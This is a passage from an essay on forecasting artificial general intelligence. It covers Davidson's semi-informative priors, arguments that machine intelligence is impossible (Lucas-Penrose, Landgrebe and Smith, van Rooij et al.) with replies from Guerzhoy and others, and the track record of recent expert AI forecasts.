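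The start date can matter much more if we treat it carelessly. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a sceptic could start counting in 5000 BC. Nearly 7,000 years of failure would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But a Bronze Age year produced far less new technology than a recent one. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, the years before 1956 count as about 139 modern ones, and the chance is 3.1%.

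Starting later has the opposite effect. A forecaster who agrees with Bostrom that the early computers were too slow might start in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as Davidson attributes to a brain. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to only 4.8% if X = 300, but from 12% to 19% if X = 50. The increase is larger at X = 50 because the failures before 2000, which she now ignores, would have lowered her estimate more if she had expected AGI sooner.

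### Where does 1/300 come from?

The result depends most on the first-trial probability. A value of 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9%. Davidson tries to narrow down the first-trial probability with four reference classes.

He thinks the most relevant comparison is with ambitious technologies that look feasible and that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists eleven past examples, which took a median of 75 years. Since the list favours fields that succeeded, he also makes a more conservative estimate, which gives AGI a 25% chance in its first hundred years of research, or about 1/300 in the first year. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance in fifty years, or about 1/50 in the first year.

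Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. He calculates that if there have been two in history, AGI's chance in the first year should be below 1/130, because AGI is only one of the things that could cause the next transformation. He also considers the other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had as good a chance as an optimist gives AGI, we should expect implausibly many of them within a decade. He very tentatively takes this as a reason to keep AGI's chance below 1/100.

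The best data are about mathematics. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI, so Davidson gives this reference class the least weight.

He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

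Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's report, gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. This appears to be a mistake, since 4% is his estimate for AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant an even chance of AGI by 1980, and it would give about a 15% chance by 2036.

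### Counting research and computing power

If each calendar year is one trial, a year in the 1950s, when the AI field was tiny, counts as much as 2020. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI needs, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years seems about as likely to produce it as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

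If research grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of these trials, and faster growth means more of them. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson treats this as normal growth, for which the calendar-year results would be right. AI research seems to have grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year contains about two and a half times as many trials. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299+160+40), or 8%. The extra trials still to come raise this chance by more than the extra failures lower it.

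In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson averages four ways of working out how much might be enough:

- He compares computation with research. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. He therefore assumes that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computation. This gives about 11% for AGI by 2036.
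- He supposes that AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a system uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years, perhaps 10^24 operations. This gives 12%.
- He supposes that the even chance comes only at 10^41 operations, an estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. He starts counting at 10^21, about what a brain does in two weeks. This gives 17%.
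- He spreads most of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41. This gives 22%.

Requiring as much computation as evolution gives a higher probability than requiring only thirty years of one brain, because the count of failures starts later. Someone using the evolution requirement starts counting at 10^21 operations, which systems had only recently passed in 2020, and so has seen few failures. Someone using the brain requirement expected success by 10^24 operations and had been counting since 1956, and by 2020 systems had already covered most of that range. The average of the four methods is 15%.

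### From 1% to 18%

Davidson's overall estimate gives 30% weight each to the versions based on calendar years, research and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusts these weights for the failures up to 2020, reducing the weight of any version that made AGI by then likely.

He uses the example of a button to explain why the weights have to change. The button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Alex thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and refuses to change his mind. He gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But he also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%. After each silent press, he should have become more confident that the button never makes a sound.

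The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computation and 20% on impossibility, the chance by 2036 is 1%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and more weight on research and computation, it is 18%. Reporting only the 8% leaves out this disagreement, and someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI might reasonably treat an 8% that could easily have been 1% or 18% differently from an 8% based on good statistics.

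### How much more likely is impossibility?

If we leave out the weight on impossibility, every version of the model implies that AGI will eventually arrive as long as the effort keeps growing. We can add impossibility with Bayes' theorem, as before. If AGI is impossible, n failures are certain. If it is possible, their probability is (X−1)/(X−1+n). The failures therefore multiply the odds of impossibility by

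1 + n/(X−1)

X−1 is the median wait the forecaster expected at the start, so the size of the update depends on how long failure has lasted relative to that wait. The table applies this to 64 years of failure and a forecaster who gave impossibility a 10% chance in 1956. The row for 1/21 represents someone who, like Simon, expected success within about twenty years.

| First-trial probability | Median wait expected in 1956 | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible | Chance of AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility | Chance of AGI by 2036, including impossibility |
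|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 88% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1/21 | 20 years | 32% | 16% | 11% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 15% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 12% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 11% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Failure is strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who expected quick success. At 1/300, the probability of impossibility barely changes. The forecaster with three hypotheses in the last section also started at 10%, but she ended at 32% because she had thought HLMI would probably be easy.

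Greater early optimism doesn't always lead to a higher figure in the last column. Someone who used Laplace's rule in 1956 would now be more doubtful about AGI by 2036 than someone who started at 1/300. The forecaster using Laplace's rule was so sure of early success that, when it did not come, impossibility became by far the best explanation.

Davidson's own calculations start from 20% instead of 10%. That probability rises to 23% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 29% with 1/100, and 67% with 1/10. He finds 67% implausibly high and counts this as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20. But using the model to show that failure is weak evidence of impossibility would then be partly circular, because we would have rejected high first-trial probabilities for making failure strong evidence. The reference classes are a better reason to reject them, because they don't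 depend on what happened after 1956.

He gives impossibility a small starting weight because humans show that general intelligence can exist and because most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle. Some of that weight is for the view that AGI requires so many separate achievements that a century of work would almost certainly not be enough.

His model also allows AGI to be possible but not arrive for an extremely long time. If the number of AI researchers stopped growing in 2100, each further 1% increase in total research would take longer than the last. In that case, one version of the model that assigns no probability to AGI being impossible still gives a 41% chance that people would not have built it after 1.2 million years of effort.

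### Objections to the model

The model's most obvious flaw is that it gives every trial the same unknown chance of success. Each failure can only lower the forecaster's estimate of that chance, so she must think that AGI was more likely in 1957 than in any later year. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic and discusses the problem further in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

As one remedy, he supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25%, lowering the probability in the early decades raises it in later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. He thinks other reasonable models would also change his results by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument is not conclusive.

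These results assume we know only that at least one achievement is missing. Suppose we also knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work on each. If Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A sceptic can therefore arrive at a very low probability, but only by showing which achievements are missing and that reaching one would not help with the others.

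A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the result useless and objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones. Nothing in 1956 was a distinct first attempt to build AGI, but Davidson mostly chooses the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance in a hundred years. He could state the whole model as a probability for each period without mentioning trials. The objection is therefore a good one against Laplace's rule, for which the first trial matters a great deal, but it does little to undermine Davidson's version. It is still hard to say whether 25% in a hundred years is reasonable.

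Davidson also leaves out how close researchers are to AGI, which many people would consider the most important evidence. He does this because he wants a starting point that people can adjust when they look at actual AI systems. In 2021 he thought those systems were too limited for AGI to arrive within a few years. If we assume AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

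Almost all of that fall comes from having less time left, not from learning that AGI is harder. In the calendar-year version with X = 300, five more years of failure reduce the chance from 4.2% to 2.9%, with eleven years left instead of sixteen. Evidence about actual systems can also raise the estimate. The expert surveys that Davidson cites produced higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades than his model did.

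The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Someone who compares AGI with immortality will start from a much lower probability than someone who compares it with the moon landing, and the model provides no way to determine which comparison is better. Davidson replies that several weak comparisons can together narrow the range, and he invites readers to enter their own numbers. He had not tested the method on technologies that people hoped for in 1920, which would have shown whether it usually gives sensible probabilities.

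He also had to choose the starting probability in 2021, when he already knew that 64 years of attempts had failed. If knowing this led him to choose a lower one, the model counts the same failures twice.

The economist Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasted papers that state their assumptions clearly at the start with those that force readers to dig for them. Davidson says at the start of the published report that the first-trial probability matters most. But much of his reasoning for setting it at 1/300 is in separate supplements, so a reader who sees only the formulas could easily think the answer is more objective than it is.

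### The count since 2020

Davidson's figures for computation end with GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations. Companies have trained much larger models since. He treats each 1% increase in computation as a trial, and a tenfold increase contains about 231 of them. If the largest system now used a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, there would have been almost 700 new trials. He counted about 4,100 trials from 1956 to 2020, and his central assumptions implied about 1,000 more by 2036.

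If all of these new trials failed, a forecaster should become only slightly more pessimistic about each further increase. When Davidson compares computation with research, his central numbers imply that the first tenfold increase in computation after GPT-3 had about a 2.2% chance of producing AGI. After a thousandfold increase without success, the next tenfold increase would have a chance of just over 2%. Rapid growth in computation would still make AGI more likely in any given year, because each year would contain more trials. But after that thousandfold increase, a system would have used about 300 times as much computation as a brain does in thirty years. Its failure would count more heavily against a forecast that gave AGI an even chance of arriving by that point.

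All of this assumes that nobody has built AGI yet, which was easy to assume in 2021 but is now disputed. The model doesn't allow for partial success, so a forecaster has to decide whether the latest systems meet Davidson's definition, which includes doing virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. If she thinks they do, she should stop counting failures and reconsider her first-trial probability. The chance of AGI within seventy years of 1956 was 19% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 41% with 1/100, so its arrival would be evidence that 1/300 was too low.

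## Are there other arguments that machine intelligence is impossible?

Missed dates are weak evidence about whether machine intelligence is impossible, so forecasters have to judge that from arguments about mathematics, computers and brains. A sound argument of this kind would have been just as sound in 1950, before any prediction had failed.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem of mathematical logic proves that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, has defended versions of the argument since 1989. If they are right, no computer, however fast, can do everything a human mathematician can.

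Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, specified so exactly that a machine could check every proof. Suppose a formal system F includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel found a way to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove this statement".

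Suppose F proved G. F is strong enough to check the proof mechanically, so it would also prove that F proves G. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G.

Lucas and Penrose go further and argue that no person is equivalent to a program. A program that proves theorems is equivalent to a formal system, so there is a statement G that it can never prove. A person can follow the reasoning above and see that G is true, so she can do something the program can't. In their view, the same holds for every other program.

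This last step assumes that people can recognise G as true for every such system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon calls this assumption problematic in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a program can prove that much about itself. To do better than the program, a person has to know that F is consistent, and she would have no way to find that out for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms he hoped would give arithmetic a secure foundation, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

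Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning were such a system, she could not prove that it was consistent. People do seem to be unable to prove this about their own reasoning.

A human mathematician may also be inconsistent, since people hold beliefs that contradict one another, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem places no limit on what an inconsistent system can prove. A defender of Lucas can reply that in ordinary logic a single contradiction lets you prove anything, whereas a mathematician who finds a contradiction corrects it. But a programmer could write a program that corrects its contradictions too.

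An early critic applied the argument to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true, and anyone else can assert it without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't show that other people have mental powers Lucas lacked.

If the argument worked, it would show that intelligence is logically impossible for digital computers, but not for every machine, and it doesn't rely on past failures. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be another kind of computational process, which no ordinary computer can carry out. Someone who understood that process might be able to build a machine that used it.

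Penrose's argument also does not rule out most of HLMI. Jonathan Simon points out that people might cope with a complicated world using only computable abilities, even if they could also recognise truths that no computer can prove. An accountant or a translator never has to recognise that a formal system's statement G is true, so a machine could fail Penrose's test and still do most human intellectual work.

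### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do not think that the brain does anything a computer couldn't calculate. They think that nobody will ever know what to tell the computer. In October, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defended their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* against its critics. They hold that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, for roughly these reasons:

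1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have general human intelligence.

They use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system keeps gaining and losing parts, draws energy from outside, and behaves differently in different contexts. It is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which behave in ways that explicit equations can capture.

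In the new paper, they stress above all that complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases can differ from what happens to one case over time. They borrow an example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the total held by a large enough crowd grows by about 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half her rounds, and a win followed by a loss leaves her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. After a hundred rounds, the average holding is about 131 times the original stake because a few players are extremely rich, while the typical player has lost more than 99% of her stake.

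Training gives a machine learning program a small average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similar error on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails because people and their surroundings never stop changing.

The gamble is a poor example for their purpose. It is non-ergodic, but a few lines of arithmetic model it perfectly. They warn that it does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument needs some other feature that makes those systems impossible to model. A program may also do well without a guarantee that what it has learned will still apply. Much of what a woman learned at home helps her when she moves to a foreign city, even though she had no guarantee that it would.

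### How good does the model have to be?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues against the second premise. He distinguishes emulating a mind (copying how it works in detail) from simulating it (getting the same results by any method). There is no generic human brain to copy, and people vary a good deal in intelligence, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

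Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require a perfect model. They say nobody can explain, exactly or approximately, how even a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, let alone build a machine that does the same. So the dispute is about whether any model could be good enough.

One argument for impossibility rests partly on the claim that errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially, so an approximate model soon departs from reality. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular system will do, but a much smaller one for building another system of the same kind. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Buffalo on a given day next spring, but it can simulate a realistic spring. Similarly, a simulated accountant whose thoughts soon diverged from the original's could still do the accounts.

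Jonathan Simon makes a related distinction between reproducing the exact course of a particular brain and producing something of the same general type. He grants that exact reproduction may be impossible, but this would not show that brains aren't computers. Emulation in the second sense doesn't require an exact model.

He also doubts that coping with the world requires an adequate model of it. People can't reliably beat the stock market or predict the weather a month ahead, so they don't cope in the most demanding sense either, and a computer might cope in any weaker sense. He uses space travel to show what approximation can do. Nobody has a general formula for how several bodies move under one another's gravity, but NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home.

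### Unknown mathematics

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Rapaport splits this premise into the claim that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems and the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but most of their book is evidence for the first.

Landgrebe and Smith say machine intelligence is impossible in the same sense as solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* points out that Landgrebe and Smith give no comparable proof. They argue that modelling complex systems would take a discovery more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and they cite the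 physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a discovery. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, either.

This argument does depend on past failures, but by mathematicians and physicists rather than AI forecasters. In some ways this is better evidence. Very able people have worked on turbulence for well over a century, knowing that they wanted equations that predict how a fluid will move, and have not found them. But people built steam engines without such equations, and a machine that only has to act sensibly in a complex world may not need them either.

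### Could a computer simulate a brain?

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and a brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain and so reproduce its intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that simulating a brain would require the right equations and the brain's exact starting state. They say nobody could measure that state, because a brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles, all exchanging energy with their surroundings. These are fair objections to the view that Deutsch's principle makes machine intelligence likely soon.

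But Landgrebe and Smith also make the word "impossible" much weaker. They write that they don't claim a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew its dynamics, only that we can't get that knowledge. So the machine might be consistent with logic and physics, but people would never find out how to build it. Even this weaker claim is hard to establish by counting particles, because a machine that does intellectual work need not begin as a copy of a particular brain at a particular moment.

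Their last reply is that an exact simulation of one brain would still not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true but irrelevant, because the person whose brain was simulated had no such model either and could still hold down a job. If the simulation worked as well as she did, it would be HLMI.

Landgrebe and Smith treat a similar argument about neural networks in the same way. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as you like. Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks can therefore represent a great deal. They object that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function, while human behaviour keeps changing. The theorem refutes the claim that networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour,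 but it leaves open whether anyone can find the right network.

They answer people who cite high benchmark scores by saying that test questions leak into training data and that developers tune their models to the tests. They concede that this weakens the evidence for general intelligence but does not show that it is impossible. They also predict that models will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material is absent from their training data. If reviewers confirm the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI announced in October, it will be hard for them to explain, because no one had published such a disproof for the models to learn. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike looking after children in a playground.

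### Learning to behave like a person

Landgrebe and Smith also seem to overlook, in their second premise, that engineers can train a program on examples, as they do for translation, without first having a model of the behaviour they want. The training can succeed even if nobody understands the resulting program.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that a program with human-like behaviour can't be found in any realistic amount of time. They agree that such a program exists, because they accept that thinking is a form of computation.

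They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

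To make this exact, they write each situation s as a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. A program that picked a behaviour at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. If ten behaviours out of a thousand were human-like, for example, that would be 1%. Dr. Ingenia needs a program A for which

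Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Her method only has to find one with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small and can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no fast method can reach this target, even though it looks easy. "Fast" has the same meaning here as it did for P and NP. They start from another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

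Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could apply it to the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. She would then test the resulting program on new strings, repeat the process several times, and keep the best result. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, she could conclude with high probability that none existed. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed nobody can do, so she can't have such a method.

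Van Rooij and colleagues infer that human-like AI is possible in principle but infeasible to build this way. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that looks human in easy tests but fails rigorous ones. They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because making and joining the pieces quickly would be a fast way to make the whole.

### Guerzhoy's objection

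Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the problem that van Rooij and colleagues describe, which is learning from human behaviour, and Perfect-vs-Chance, the problem in their proof. The labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern, as long as a fast program can generate the examples. The proof rules out only a method that works on every such pattern, so there could still be a method that works well on human behaviour but fails on other patterns.

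Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone learning to predict chess players' moves, for example, can ignore illegal ones. Photographs also have structure that a learning method can exploit.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would show that no program can feasibly learn the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones.

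3-SAT, the problem about switches, illustrates the mistake. It is NP-complete, but some lists of conditions are still easy. For example, a fast algorithm can solve any list in which each condition concerns only two switches. To show that a particular list is hard, you have to look at that list. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

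The proof in "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" sets no lower limit on the difficulty of a real engineer's task. It requires the method used by an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, to work on every pattern that a fast program can generate, which no real engineer needs. The paper argues that its assumptions make her task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Her perfect data and very low target do make her task easier, but having to handle every pattern makes it harder.

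According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only patterns a fast program can generate, rather than every possible pattern. Guerzhoy answers that these still include a great many patterns that humans never produce. Some come from cryptography and hide the regularities that a learner would have to find.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people sometimes produce such patterns too. For example, someone can encrypt a message with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so a machine that failed at this would not fall short of human ability. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would also need to define "human-like" precisely and consider the built-in tendencies of real learning methods, some of which suit certain kinds of data especially well. He does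 not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would not quite apply to HLMI. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what a person might do, while HLMI only has to do the work at least as well as a person. AlphaGo won partly with moves that surprised human experts, and programs can learn such games by self-play, without human examples. So the theorem would count against one method, learning from examples of human behaviour.

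The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not depend on the failed predictions, though they cite the failures of present systems as what it would lead us to expect. As is usual for results of this kind, it rests on an unproved assumption, in this case one much like P≠NP.

Many less formal arguments against language models also concern learning. One popular argument compares them to programs that predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a program can't add arbitrarily long numbers, because the digits it needs may be too far back. If language models were limited in the same way, they could never do most intellectual work. But Guerzhoy observes that neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so a critic usually has to argue that training won't find the right one. He formulated several such arguments precisely and found that even those were far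 from being proved. If a critic did prove one, people might still build HLMI with a different kind of program.

### The example of the brain

The main argument that machine intelligence is possible is much simpler. Bostrom argued that brains are physical and produce intelligence, so some physical process can produce it.

The philosopher David Chalmers developed the argument in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent ones. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. He concludes that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence of its own, people should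 be able to produce it too.

Few of the opponents deny that the brain is physical. Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict form of materialism, and Penrose looks for the source of thought in physics. But Penrose denies that a digital computer could emulate a brain, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that people will ever know enough to emulate one. Pointing out that brains are made of ordinary matter therefore doesn't answer either objection.

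The version based on evolution is a better answer to Landgrebe and Smith. Natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, and parents produce intelligent children without one. So intelligence can arise without anybody first understanding how it works. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that neither evolution nor parents build computers. But to defend the second premise, they would then have to explain why building an intelligent computer requires an adequate model when growing an intelligent animal doesn't.

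In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against the idea that producing intelligence is computationally intractable. He points out that a physical process on Earth produced people. If producing intelligence is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an accident.

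That dilemma is a problem for anyone who holds that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level intelligence. It is less of a problem for the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution worked by keeping whatever survived and never had to imitate people from examples of their behaviour.

The possibility that intelligence evolved by a rare accident is also harder to dismiss than it seems, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, because of a selection effect. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who asks how likely it was will be living on a planet where it arose. Our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence that evolution usually does, or that people could repeat the result with a reasonable amount of effort.

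The argument from the brain therefore doesn't establish how much machine intelligence would cost or when it would arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but a machine that did the same work might need a power station. Such a machine could still be HLMI, but it would cost too much to be AGI in Davidson's sense. Chalmers thought that human-level AI would probably arrive within centuries if nothing prevented it, and he could be right even if every date predicted in this history was too early.

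The argument also doesn't settle whether a digital computer is enough. A computer could probably reproduce intelligence if it depends only on the pattern of signals between neurons. But if intelligence depends on a physical process that no computer can imitate, people might have to build the machine from other materials, perhaps even living cells. A forecaster who is certain that brains are physical but sees a 10% chance that only such a machine could think should therefore assign the same probability to HLMI being impossible for any computer.

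## How have more recent AI forecasts turned out?

Many AI forecasts made since 2014 concern events narrower than HLMI that have already happened or failed to happen. This makes them a better record to learn from than the pioneers' dates for a forecaster who finds the arguments for impossibility weak but still has to decide when to expect HLMI. Some of these forecasts expected events earlier than they happened, and others expected them later.

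Bostrom's forecast for Go proved too slow. Two years before AlphaGo's win, he estimated that programs would take about a decade to beat the best human players. By 2012 they had reached 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, and they had been gaining about one dan a year. Strictly speaking he was not wrong, because his estimate assumed that this rate would continue. The rate jumped when DeepMind turned to neural networks, a change that nobody could have predicted by extending the earlier trend.

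### Thirty-two tasks with dates

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would manage each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay or beating people at the video game Angry Birds. After ChatGPT came out, the essayist Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using the median year by which respondents gave each task a 50% chance of being achieved. Their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one task, beating people at Angry Birds, fell outside the range they were 90% sure of, because machines failed to do it in time.

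Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different researchers. AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being accomplished so soon. They also predicted future dates for some things AI had already done. For example, a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected such a program in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT did five more of the tasks, according to the judges. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

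Alexander suspects that people asked when AI will be able to do a task answer with a habitual number of years rather than a particular date. If a researcher says "six years" to mean that a task is hard but feasible, she will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If everyone answered this way, the median forecasts would have moved by six years between the surveys, instead of staying the same as they would if people kept to their original dates. The median for the typical task moved by three years. So the 2016 group may have done well partly because the numbers of years they usually give happened to match AI's progress over the next few years.

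The researchers' answers about human-level machines were even less stable. In 2016, Grace asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138, 77 years later, even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

Alexander could not yet grade the forecasts with the most distant dates. The 2016 group expected machines to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. If some of those proofs are correct and good enough for such journals, the 2016 group's date was about forty years too late.

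### Surprise at language models

Professional forecasters were surprised too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. They predicted the best scores by June 2022 on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare AI systems. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high school mathematics contests.

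According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57%, and it rose to 68%. On MATH, they expected a rise from about 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%, so the gain was about seven times what they had predicted. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH.

He adjusted quickly. The results for July 2023 fell close to the middle of the forecasts he published in mid-2022, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. But the researchers who answered Grace's survey in the summer of 2022 still didn't foresee what ChatGPT would soon do, so learning to predict test scores apparently didn't help people predict when a machine would write a decent essay.

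Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, said that the speed of progress had completely surprised him. Such remarks are weaker evidence than the contest, because people who are not surprised have less reason to say so.

According to Planned Obsolescence, machines fell behind the 2016 forecasts in games and robotics but ran ahead of them in language and programming. Shifting all the forecast dates in the same direction would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

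### A tournament with prizes

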